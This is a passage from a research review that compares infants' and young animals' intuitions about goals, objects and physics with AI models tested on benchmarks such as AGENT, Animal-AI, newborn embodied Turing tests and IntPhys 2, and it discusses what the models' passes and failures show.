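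This comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it may seem. Infants' looking times vary so much that their average Z-scores are all close to zero, so measuring distance from those averages favours a viewer with no preferences. In the invented example, the network gives the same answer as the infants but is 0.70 away from them, while a viewer with no preference is 0.13 away. The measure penalises a network for being more consistent than infants as well as for being wrong. The direction of the results is more informative, and the networks clearly differed from infants in direction on the goal-directed task.

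Even where a network seemed to do better than infants, a simple heuristic may explain the result. Gandhi and colleagues had found that their networks tended to predict that the agent would move to the closer object. In the inaccessible-goal task, a network that has learned only that agents go to objects they can reach will make a more certain prediction when one object is walled off. Its error will therefore be lower for that video, regardless of what it has encoded about the agent's preference.

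### AGENT: a model that plans and one that does not

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, built a benchmark of 3D animations with ramps, walls and gaps in the floor. It has four scenarios based on infant experiments:

- Goal preferences: an agent that chose one object should choose it again when the layout changes.
- Action efficiency: an agent should stop jumping when there is nothing to jump over.
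- Unobserved constraints: if an agent jumps behind a screen, the screen should fall to reveal an obstacle.
- Cost-reward trade-offs: an agent that crosses a harder obstacle for one object than for another should prefer the first when both are available.

Each scenario has several types of scene, so that a model can't succeed by following a simple rule. In one type, for instance, the surprising path goes straight through a wall, so a model that always predicts the straightest path will fail. Shu and colleagues checked the videos with 300 adults but no infants, and individual adults' ratings ordered the pairs correctly 91% of the time.

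They tested two models. BIPaCK has a planner and a physics engine built in. It assumes that an agent picks the path that maximises

reward of the object reached − total cost of the movements

and it estimates the rewards and costs from the videos. Its surprise score is the distance between the path it predicts and the path the agent takes. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns to predict paths from examples, with no planner. The researchers tested both on kinds of scene that they had seen in training, and then held some back. In one test they left out a single type of scene, and in another a whole scenario.

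| Training | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| All types of scene | 96% | 86% |
| One type left out | 94% | 63% |
| One scenario left out | 94% | 74% |

The network was correct on all of the through-the-wall scenes when they were part of its training. When the researchers left out only this type of scene, it was correct on 5%, so it nearly always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than the path round it. When they left out the whole action-efficiency scenario, it was again correct on all of them. Leaving out one type probably did more harm because, in that test, each copy of the network trained on only one scenario.

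Both models received the position, size and category of everything in the scene, so differences in perception do not explain the gap. But BIPaCK had several advantages at once: a planner, the physics engine that the planner needs to calculate the effort of actions, and a built-in assumption from Shu and colleagues that goals are objects. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### A Bayesian observer

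Gandhi and colleagues thought this approach would be difficult to extend to their own benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues did so a year later in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). Their model infers two hidden properties of an agent, its preferences and its efficiency, from the agent's movements, and carries these inferences from one trial to the next.

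It assumes that the probability of an action a from position s is proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent begins with that action, and β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose that a direct step leads to a total cost of 5 and a sideways step to a total cost of 7. At the highest efficiency the model allows (β = 0.8), the direct step is about five times as likely as the sideways one. At the lowest (β = 0.2), it is only about one and a half times as likely. After eight efficient trials the model gives more weight to high values of β, so a sudden detour forces a large revision, which counts as surprise.

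The model learns an agent's preferences in a similar way. It starts by treating two objects as equally likely to be chosen. If the agent's goal is clear on every trial, then after n choices of the same object the model gives that object a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. After eight trials this is 90%. The model keeps separate estimates for each agent, so its estimate for a new agent starts at 50%.

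The model was correct on more than 94% of pairs in every task. It read the positions of everything from data files that come with the benchmark instead of processing the pictures, though a version that worked from 3D scenes did about as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also supplied the rules for keys and locks, and a rule that agents disregard objects they cannot reach. They used 220 artificial episodes to tune how the model converts surprise into a plausibility rating. Some of these episodes were implausible, unlike any in the benchmark's own training set.

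### Transformers and added social tasks

Other researchers tried to raise scores with learning alone. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. To save memory, they gave it only the three patches of each frame that had changed most, which usually contain the agent. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a more general transformer only to predict the next frame. The table compares both with the Bayesian model and the video network from 2021.

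| Task | Bayesian model | 2021 video network | Hein and Diepold | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Multi-agent | 99.2% | 50.3% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | 74.0% | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Efficient agent | 95.8% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6% | 50.1% | 29.5% | 80.4% |
| Instrumental action | 98.5% | 79.9% | 92.6% | 58.9% |

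Both transformers learned something about which object an agent prefers, unlike the earlier networks. Hein and Diepold's was almost as accurate with one familiarisation trial as with eight. But in its predicted frames, the key usually vanished on the first step, before the agent had touched it. The key is always beside the agent in the training scenes, and in 47% of cases the transformer predicted, at least in part, that the agent's first step would land on the key, however far away it was. Its score of 92.6% on the instrumental task therefore does not show that it had learned what the key does.

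Hein and Diepold consider the score of 29.5% for the inefficient agent closer to infants' behaviour than a high score would be, because infants seemed to expect efficiency from every agent. But the benchmark and the infant experiment don't measure the same thing. The full benchmark compares two agents, one previously efficient and one not, that both make a detour. Each infant saw a single inefficient agent make a detour in one video and take a short path in the other.

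In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) combined a transformer with a network that represents a scene as a set of related objects. They report that the combined model can tie preferences to particular agents, the task on which both transformers scored no better than chance.

Li and colleagues also wrote eight new tasks about how agents treat and understand one another. In two of them, an agent's goal object moves to another room. The agent should look in the new room if it saw the move and in the old room if it did not. The transformer was correct on 97.5% of pairs when the agent saw the move and 2.4% when it did not. It evidently predicted that the agent would go wherever the object was, regardless of what the agent had seen. Running only the first task would have suggested near-perfect understanding. On tasks about whether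 an agent approaches one that helped it or avoids one that hindered it, the transformer scored 61% and 58%. Li and colleagues report no infant data for these videos, so the correct answers come from studies with other displays.

### Language models and Woodward's test

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, gave a version of Woodward's test to 200 adults and eight models that accept video and answer in words. In each scene, a person or animal walked to one of two objects, or a pendulum knocked a ball-like object towards one of them. The two objects then switched places, and the viewer chose which of two pictures came next. The correct picture showed the person or animal going to the same object as before, or the ball going to the same side.

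Their accuracy figures reflect both whether a model treats the two kinds of mover differently and whether it generally favours the object or the side. To separate these effects, the next table gives the percentage of trials on which each viewer chose the same *object*.

| Viewer | Living agent | Ball or similar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
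| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished living agents from balls, choosing the object far more often for living agents. It was still correct on only 37% of trials with a living agent, because it strongly favoured the same side. The three older or smaller models missing from the table made little distinction or, like GPT-4o, a slight one in the wrong direction. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The training text of these eight models may also have included descriptions of Woodward's experiment, or of people and their preferences.

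### Learning or construction

A model with a built-in planner passes the efficient-path task partly because its designers programmed in the assumption that agents are efficient. Li and colleagues make this objection to both BIPaCK and the Bayesian model. They point out that such models do well on artificial benchmarks that rest on similar assumptions, but may do badly in real situations that their designers did not anticipate.

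The objection is right about the assumptions, but the Bayesian model also worked out from eight trials which object a particular agent prefers and how efficient that agent is. The networks of 2021 could not do this after thousands of training episodes. The Bayesian model's success is evidence that these assumptions are sufficient for the tasks, but it does not show where a learner might get them.

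The networks learned from scenes in which every agent was efficient, because the benchmark's designers had programmed the agents that way. A network that predicts short paths after such training has learned the assumption of efficiency from the data. It may have learned it too rigidly, since its training included no inefficient agents.

Defenders of built-in models can reply that infants may have such assumptions too. Spelke holds that infants have a unified set of abstract concepts about agents, including efficiency and goals. On this view, a built-in planner is a hypothesis about what a baby starts with, so it should not be criticised for not learning. In Woodward's account, by contrast, infants come to understand other people's goals through their own experience of acting. The benchmark study's results cannot show which account is right, because the infants were 11 months old and had been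 reaching for things for half their lives. Their success does show that they could apply what they knew to plain shapes seen from above, after only eight short videos. Gandhi and colleagues cite experiments with infants too young to reach as evidence that infants' inferences about goals go beyond what they have seen or done themselves.

If the Bayesian model is a hypothesis about infants, it should also predict their failures. It scores above 96% on three tasks in which infants showed no reliable preference, and 99% on the multi-agent task, in which infants tended to look longer at the outcome the model rates as more plausible. The model might still describe infants' expectations about goals correctly if novelty and confusion about the key also affected their looking. To test this, researchers could show the new agent in both outcomes of the multi-agent task, which would remove the difference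 in novelty, and let infants use a similar key beforehand, which would make its purpose clear. If infants then looked longer at the outcomes the model rates as implausible, the case for the model would be much stronger.

Another experiment could test how readily the assumption of efficiency can be learned. Researchers could remove it from the Bayesian model, so that the model began by treating detours and short paths as equally likely, and then count the training scenes the model needed to learn it. If a few dozen were enough, an infant could plausibly learn it from watching people at home.

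## Tests in which the agent must search, choose or move

In most of the tests described so far, infants only have to watch and networks only have to predict. In a search task, an infant has to want the hidden object, remember where it went, and reach for the right place before seeing where it is. A correct search is therefore hard to explain as a reaction to something odd in the display, but an incorrect search is harder to interpret because any of these steps could have failed.

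### The A-not-B error

In Piaget's best-known search task, an experimenter hides a toy under cloth A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy under cloth B while the infant watches. Infants up to about ten months old often reach for A again, although B is just as close. Most stop making this A-not-B error by 12 months.

Infants of eight or nine months can retrieve a toy from one hiding place but often fail when there are two, according to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*. Their success with one hiding place shows that they want the toy and can lift a cloth to get it. Piaget concluded that their idea of the object was still tied to the action that had uncovered it before.

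*Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes evidence for explanations other than Piaget's. Harris found that ten-month-olds made more errors when they had to wait five seconds before searching than when they could search at once. Piaget's account does not explain why a short wait should change what an infant knows about objects. Diamond argued that infants have to remember B during the wait and resist repeating a reach to A that has worked before.

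Smith and Thelen give the body a larger role in explaining the A-not-B error. Ten-month-olds who sat for the trials at A and then stood for the trial at B could search correctly. Standing gives an infant no new information about hidden objects, so this result too counts against Piaget's explanation. It fits Diamond's explanation if a habit formed while sitting is weaker when the infant stands.

### Two-year-olds and the hidden shelf

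Some search failures last much longer. In 1992 Spelke and colleagues dropped an object behind a screen that partly hid a shelf. Four-month-olds looked longer when the object turned up on the floor below the shelf than when it was resting on the shelf. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, turned this into a search task. Children watched three times as a ball fell behind a screen and landed on the stage floor. An experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another directly below, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. Once the screen was removed, the child had to take the cup that held the ball.

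| Children | What they saw first | Chose the upper cup |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | Ball landing on the floor, then shelf added | 40% |
| Two-year-olds | Ball landing on the shelf, in place from the start | 80% |
| Two-year-olds | No falling ball | 83% |
| Two-and-a-half-year-olds | Ball landing on the floor, then shelf added | 93% |

When no ball fell, two-year-olds preferred the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach. Yet most children in the main group chose the lower cup, where the ball had landed before. The second group's results show that the children did not simply expect falling things to end up at the bottom. But the second group could also succeed by searching where the ball had landed before, so these results don't show that the children understood solidity.

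*Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) reviews a harder version, in which a ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stops the ball, and the top of the wall sticks up above the screen, next to the correct door. Two-year-olds search eagerly but do no better than chance, and children do not solve the task until about three. In one study, only 2 of 18 two-year-olds beat chance, even though they saw the ball stop against the wall before the screen came down and so did not have to predict where it would stop. In another, two-year-olds looked at the wall on 20% of trials, and on those trials they opened the correct door 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

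In a 2003 study, the same children took a looking test and a search test. They looked longer when the ball turned up on the wrong side of the wall, but the two-and-a-half-year-olds then failed to find it in the search test. One explanation is that a child can notice afterwards that a ball is in the wrong place without having predicted the right one. A 2006 study by Mash and colleagues is evidence against this. A puppet opened a door and found nothing, and two-year-olds looked longer if the ball should have been there. They had not yet seen the ball anywhere else, so they seem to have predicted its position. But the puppet had found the ball behind the correct door on ten other trials, so the children may have learned during the session where to expect it.

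Keen and Shutts suggest that toddlers have difficulty representing a layout with several elements, in this case the ball, the wall and the door. Others think that the looking tests overestimate what infants know. The psychologist Nora Newcombe, quoted in Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Infant Cognition*, thinks that doubts about looking time mean much of cognitive development needs rethinking. Most children cannot actively and accurately predict how an object will rotate until they are about four and a half. Her doubts apply to the 2003 study, in which the ball always rolled from the same side, so the wrong position was also a new one. The 2006 study removed that problem by rolling the ball from both sides.

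### Machine Common Sense: watching and searching

The designers of DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme wanted to know whether machines would show a similar gap. Moore and colleagues, mostly developmental psychologists, designed tests with engineers at the company CACI, while separate teams built the AI systems. By 2022 Moore's group had eight passive tasks like the plausibility test described earlier, and they expected to have about 40 tasks of various kinds by the end of the programme in 2024.

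In the passive test of object permanence, an object either disappears from where it should be or appears where it should not. Infants notice disappearances more readily than appearances, and adults do the reverse, so a system's errors could show which group it resembles. In the interactive version, a system sees a reward go behind one of two identical screens on opposite sides of a room, then must move to the correct side. As with the passive tasks, the evaluators used some objects and places only in the test.

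Moore and colleagues cite the two-year-olds in Hood's experiment as a reason to use both passive and interactive tasks. Their published results, described earlier, cover only the passive tasks and give general patterns rather than scores for each system. The interactive tasks were still in development, so the paper offers a way to compare watching with searching but does not report results from such a comparison.

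### Object permanence in Animal-AI

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated 3D arena for testing agents with tasks from animal psychology. Its standard set has 900 tasks, including some on object permanence and memory. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same arena for a more thorough test. The agents learned by reinforcement, which means that a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Here the reward came from reaching a green or yellow ball. There were three kinds of search task:

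- Cups: the ball falls into one of three enclosures. The agent can climb into any of them but cannot get out again, so it has one choice.
- Grid: the ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- Chick: the ball rolls behind a wall on one side of the arena. In some versions the lights go out while the ball is still midway between the two sides. The agent then has to use the ball's direction, or work out which wall could hide it.

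Each test also has control versions with a similar layout in which the ball stays visible. An agent that fails the control versions has trouble moving or choosing, regardless of what it expects of hidden objects.

Combining the three tasks is a further control, because only an agent that does well on all of them is likely to be tracking the ball. An agent could pass the cups and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the ball and searching from there, but this would not work after a blackout. It could pass many of the chick tasks by going behind the largest wall, but the three cups have walls of equal width and the grid has no walls.

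Voudouris and colleagues trained five agents with each of two learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3. PPO learns directly which actions lead to reward, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next. For comparison, they tested agents that moved at random, an agent with no memory that followed fixed rules (approach balls, avoid danger, go round walls), and 30 children aged four to seven. The table gives success rates for three of the Dreamer-v3 agents and the comparison groups.

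| | Basic tasks | Cups: visible | Cups: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Fixed rules, no memory | 99% | 42% | 11% | 58% | 4% | 68% | 49% |
| Dreamer trained on basic tasks | 80% | 4% | 2% | 44% | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Dreamer trained on basic and all visible tasks | 18% | 1% | 0% | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
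| Dreamer trained on basic, some visible and some hidden tasks | 11% | 6% | 7% | 21% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| Children | 99% | 47% | 61% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 68% |

The grid task gives the clearest result. The second Dreamer agent did as well as the children when the ball stayed visible, but found it only 6% of the time when it was hidden. Some of this drop may be because the agent had trained on the visible versions but not the hidden ones. The agent's failure on the cups task is not evidence about object permanence, because the agent also failed when the ball was in full view.

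On the hidden chick tasks, two of these Dreamer agents did much better than random agents. But this is weak evidence of object permanence, because the agent with no memory found the ball 49% of the time just by going round walls. No PPO agent passed more than 5% of any kind of hidden task. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence.

The children did about as well with hidden balls as with visible ones, so their mistakes probably came from difficulty controlling the game. They were much older than the infants in looking-time studies, and they played 51 tasks, while the agents played 4,202. The agents trained for ten million steps at most, and those with broader training often became worse at the basic tasks. The results therefore apply to these agents and this training, and newer or better-trained agents might do better.

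Researchers can check such tests on agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) estimated the abilities of 30 hand-made agents in Animal-AI. Some were "fraudsters", which behaved as if they had object permanence but lacked it.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) includes similar tests for robots, based on the stage of Piaget's theory in which infants make the A-not-B error. The robot sees an object disappear into one of several places and must recover it. To reproduce the error, researchers would also have to let the robot find the object at A several times first. A robot that carries nothing over from one trial to the next could not form the habit of searching at A, so avoiding the error would not show that it understands objects.

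### Chicks and agents raised in the same world

When an agent fails in Animal-AI, the cause may be its learning method or its training, which is nothing like a child's experience. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and colleagues at Indiana University try to separate the two by giving newborn chicks and artificial agents the same experience and the same test. They call this a Newborn Embodied Turing Test, and an agent passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the chicks'. They use chicks because a chick can walk on its first day and live without a parent, so researchers can control everything it sees. In an earlier study, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), agents raised with one object later preferred it to objects of a new colour or shape.

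*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the first full test, which was based on an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, meaning that they become attached to it and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed this object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen. A chick that spent more time near the original object had therefore recognised it despite the change of view.

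Pak and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and raised 312 agents in it, each with a simple body, a camera and a small neural network. Each agent's only reward came from one of three built-in forms of curiosity. The researchers stopped the learning before the test to imitate the end of the period in which chicks imprint.

| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time by the original object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
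| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which Pak and colleagues interpret as recognition tied to the original view. This interpretation is uncertain because all three kinds of curiosity rewarded the agents for novel input, whereas a chick wants to be near what it knows. Some agents may have approached the unfamiliar object because it was new.

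*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chicks and artificial agents could separate an object from its background. Each chick or agent grew up with one object rotating in front of one background, then had to choose between that object and a new one on various backgrounds. The researchers rewarded agents according to how much of their view the original object filled, and nearly all of them then learned to approach it.

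Chicks chose the original object well above chance whether the backgrounds were familiar or new, but the agents did not. The basic agents were at chance when both objects were on the familiar background or both were on new ones. They had learned to approach a combination of object and background, which earned as much reward in training as approaching the object alone.

Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, short-term memory, ten times as much training, a camera that responds mainly to change, and vision networks pretrained on large collections of images. None of these agents solved the task, although parts of some pretrained networks separated the object from the background. The researchers suspect that the agents had useful visual information but had not learned which parts of it to use. The agents could have used motion to work this out, since the object turned while the background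 stayed still. Four-month-olds use motion in a similar way when they see the two ends of a moving rod as one object.

### What matching the experience adds

If a network trained on internet videos fails a test that infants pass, it may have learned badly or seen the wrong videos. When chicks and agents have seen the same few things, an agent's failure is much less likely to be due to a difference in what they saw. Matching their experience also makes success more informative. An agent that recognised an object from new angles after seeing only that object, from a narrow range of angles, could not have relied on thousands of similar examples.

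Garimella and colleagues' agents still differed from the chicks. They saw images of 64 by 64 pixels, had only three kinds of movement, and had no needs such as food or warmth. The chicks also started with whatever evolution and development inside the egg had given them.

Other work from the same group suggests that the agents' visual experience is not the obstacle. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving through each version of the virtual chamber and trained networks on them. A simple classifier could use the networks' internal representations to recognise objects from new views, as the chicks had. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* reports the same for transformers, which have less visual structure built in. But the classifier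 in the 2024 study learned from labelled examples of the test images, while the chicks had no labels and had to act on what they saw. Like the probes used on video models, the classifier shows what information a network encodes, but researchers have to look at an agent's choices to see how much of it the agent uses.

The group also tested chicks on object permanence. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks with an object that was never hidden. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time by the correct screen in the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight still chose correctly, so they were not just going to where they had last seen the object.

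The researchers then raised four chicks in a normal world and four in one where the object always went behind one screen and came out from behind the other. After thousands of these impossible events, the second group still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. The first experiment supports the early origin well, but the second is less conclusive, because a chick that went to where the object had vanished would have done the same, and this experiment did not include the moving screen. Raising some agents in each world would be informative, since agents that learned only from the statistics of what they saw should choose opposite screens in the two worlds.

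If the ability develops before hatching, a fair comparison must give the agent prenatal experience too. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal first sees. Early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, and later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour. Untrained networks did neither. This shows that experience before birth could organise a visual system, but not that it produces an expectation about hidden objects.

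Two recent statements of the group's theory, *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* and Samantha Wood's *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (2026), argue that perception can develop when a general-purpose network learns through a specialised body. The results from networks tested with classifiers support this for object recognition, but the results from agents that had to choose for themselves support it much less, because most of those agents failed.

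### Why an agent fails

A failed search can mean that the agent does not expect the object to persist, cannot remember where it is, cannot get there, or does not want it. Each explanation requires a different check.

| What may be missing | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motor skill | Leave the object in view | Dreamer agents that failed the visible cups task |
| Motive | Offer the object beside a blank screen | Curious agents that did not imprint |
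| Memory | Vary the delay before the search | Ten-month-olds who make more errors after five seconds |
| Expectation | Measure surprise when the object is missing | Models that fail tests with matched videos |

Failures of memory and expectation are the hardest to tell apart, because an agent that has forgotten the object behaves like one that never expected it to persist. Varying the delay before the search helps to separate them. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) trained agents with delays of 0 to 30 seconds between seeing objects jump out of boxes and having to find one. An agent that succeeds after a short delay but fails after a long one has probably forgotten. If it fails even with no delay, the cause is unclear.

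Some failures fit none of the four categories. The two-year-olds in the four-door task wanted the ball, could open the doors and, according to the looking measure, expected the ball in the right place. They seem to have had trouble using that expectation to choose a door. Garimella and colleagues suspect that their agents with pretrained vision have a similar problem.

Dreamer-v3 would be a good subject for studying this gap, because it learns to predict what will happen as well as how to act. A researcher could show it a ball falling into one of the holes in the grid task, reveal that the hole is empty, and record its prediction error. The researcher could then let the same agent search. If its prediction error rose at the sight of the empty hole but it still searched in the wrong places, its failure would resemble the toddlers'. If the error did not rise, better training in how to search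 would probably not be enough.

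## What a passed test shows about generalisation

If a network's prediction error rises when a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, the network has passed a test on that scene. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the network expects hidden objects to go on existing. How far they can generalise depends on how much the test scenes differ from the training scenes and on whether other measures of the same ability agree.

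### Five claims

A pass might support any of five claims about what else the model can do. The table uses object permanence as its example.

| The model will also succeed... | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| on new examples of the same scene | Fresh videos from the same source, in which the ball starts elsewhere or moves at another speed |
| with new objects and backgrounds | Objects and settings that appeared neither in training nor while developers were choosing the model's settings |
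| on new kinds of event under the same principle | Objects that disappear from view in new ways, for instance under a lid or because the camera turns away |
| on another measure of the same ability | Results for one model from several methods, such as prediction error, a search task and questions in words |
| in ordinary surroundings | Unedited video or a working robot, with few violations and no matched video for comparison |

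Some published passes support only the claim about new examples. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on objects that jumped to random places in the same simulated settings it had trained on. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports a similar test of two world models in two of those settings, pushing a block and moving a cube. The researchers replaced either the action given to the model or the real future with one from a different clip. Both models' errors rose to between ten and a thousand times their normal level on almost every clip. The models responded very reliably, but the disruption was very large, the setting was familiar, and nothing was hidden.

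What counts as new depends on what the model was trained on. PLATO learned from computer-generated scenes, and its success with unfamiliar rabbits and bowling pins is evidence for the claim about new objects. V-JEPA learned from filmed tutorials, so the computer-generated objects and rooms in the original IntPhys were new to it. Its 98% score there already shows that it can cope with a large change in appearance.

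New kinds of event are a harder test. In Shu's experiments on goals, described earlier, a network's score on one type of scene fell from 100% to 5% when the researchers left that type out of its training.

The claim about ordinary surroundings needs yet another kind of evidence, because events that look impossible are very rare there. A hypothetical model that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of normal clips would be 90% accurate on a test with equal numbers of each. But in 10,000 ordinary clips with ten apparent violations, such as a camera fault or a conjuring trick, it would catch nine and raise 999 false alarms.

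### IntPhys 2: familiar principles in new scenes

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), because V-JEPA had almost reached a perfect score on the original IntPhys. The new benchmark tests four principles: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and other features), continuity and solidity. The original also covered permanence, continuity and the constancy of shape, so *IntPhys 2* largely tests whether success carries over to new kinds of event.

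As before, each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the possible videos, it changes course when there are bricks across the path and rolls straight on when there are none. In the impossible videos, it rolls straight on despite the bricks or changes course without them.

Every scene hides something for a while. In the original benchmark, a plain screen rose in front of the objects. Here, a turning cup, a drifting hot-air balloon or a rising sheet of fabric hides them. In other scenes, the camera may pass behind a wall and return, or turn away from a container and then back, and by then an object may have vanished or changed. People lose sight of things in the same way whenever they turn their heads. Camera movement is demanding for a network because it changes almost every pixel, even if nothing in the scene changes. Objects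 also stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

The benchmark has 1,416 videos in three parts:

- A debug set of 60 videos contains five simple scenes, each recorded three times with tiny differences such as the shape of the clouds.
- The main set of 1,012 videos has easy scenes with bright shapes on a plain floor, medium ones with more varied settings, and hard ones with realistic objects such as suitcases.
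- The held-out set of 344 videos resembles the hard scenes, always with a moving camera.

Researchers can score a model on the held-out set only by submitting its answers to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which keeps the correct answers private. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, whether deliberately or by accident.

Three people rated each ten-second video on a four-point scale from "completely implausible" to "very plausible", and the majority determined the result. They had first watched ten videos in which everything behaved normally. No one rated more than 96 videos, a limit meant to prevent the fatigue that probably affected the online workers in the original IntPhys study. Each rater saw all four versions of a scene and so had some chance to compare them, although the order was random.

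| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.75% | 53.19% |
| People (majority of three) | not given | 96.44% | 92.44% |

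On the held-out set of 172 pairs, V-JEPA got 94 right (55%) and V-JEPA 2 got 97 (56%). Random guessing would score between about 42% and 58% on a set this size 95 times in 100, so neither result can be distinguished from guessing. On the larger main set, V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is probably better than chance, although Bordes and colleagues reported the best of several settings.

The human score of 92.4% also needs adjusting, because it is the majority vote of three people, which is more accurate than one person's judgement. If each rater is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a score of 92.4% implies about 83% for one person. Since people tend to make mistakes on the same videos, one person's accuracy is probably between 83% and 92.4%. People still did far better than the models, even though they judged videos one at a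 time, while V-JEPA and the other prediction-based models had the easier task of choosing within a pair.

V-JEPA 2 scored lower than V-JEPA on IntPhys and slightly higher on IntPhys 2, while Cosmos fell from 85% on IntPhys to chance on IntPhys 2. A high score on IntPhys is therefore a poor predictor of a model's score on IntPhys 2.

### Results from 2026

Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the newest IntPhys 2 score for a video model in *PhiZero*. Their model represents changes in a scene as a sequence of learned symbols, then turns the symbols into video. For the test, they converted both videos in each pair into symbols and took the video to which the model gave the higher probability as its choice of the possible one. PhiZero was correct on 56.3% of the main set, with 61% on the easy and medium pairs but only 52% on the hard ones.

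The same model did much better on a different measure. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark in which a model continues a video of, for example, falling dominoes. On a revised version that compares the continuation with what really happened, PhiZero scored 41.2, the best of the eight models compared, while the generator it builds on scored 21.2. The method almost doubled this measure of physical understanding but left the model close to chance on the other, which is a reason not to infer success on one from success on the other.

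Esmati and colleagues found that probes on every model they tested were much less accurate on IntPhys 2 than on the older benchmarks. Even a score slightly above chance may come from cues such as jerky movement, since still-image encoders, which have no memory for hidden objects, did slightly better than V-JEPA 2 in Internò's study.

The leading language models of late 2026 appear to have no public IntPhys 2 scores. They may well score higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o did, given how well Gemini 4 Argon predicted outcomes in the Flip Test.

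### Why V-JEPA's score fell

V-JEPA was correct on only 52% of pairs in the easy scenes, which show bright shapes on a plain floor, so realistic scenery is not the main cause of the near-chance scores. The moving camera is not the main cause either, because the models were also near chance when the camera stayed still. V-JEPA 2's best result, 75% on continuity, came with a moving camera, but it covers only 68 pairs.

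Limited memory is a better explanation. A video model receives a fixed number of frames at a time, and

seconds covered = number of frames / frames per second

V-JEPA did best with 16 frames at six per second, which cover 2.7 seconds. Bordes and colleagues point out that most IntPhys 2 videos cannot be judged from so short a clip. A model can cover more time by taking more frames, which goes beyond the lengths it trained on, or by skipping frames, which makes fast movement hard to follow.

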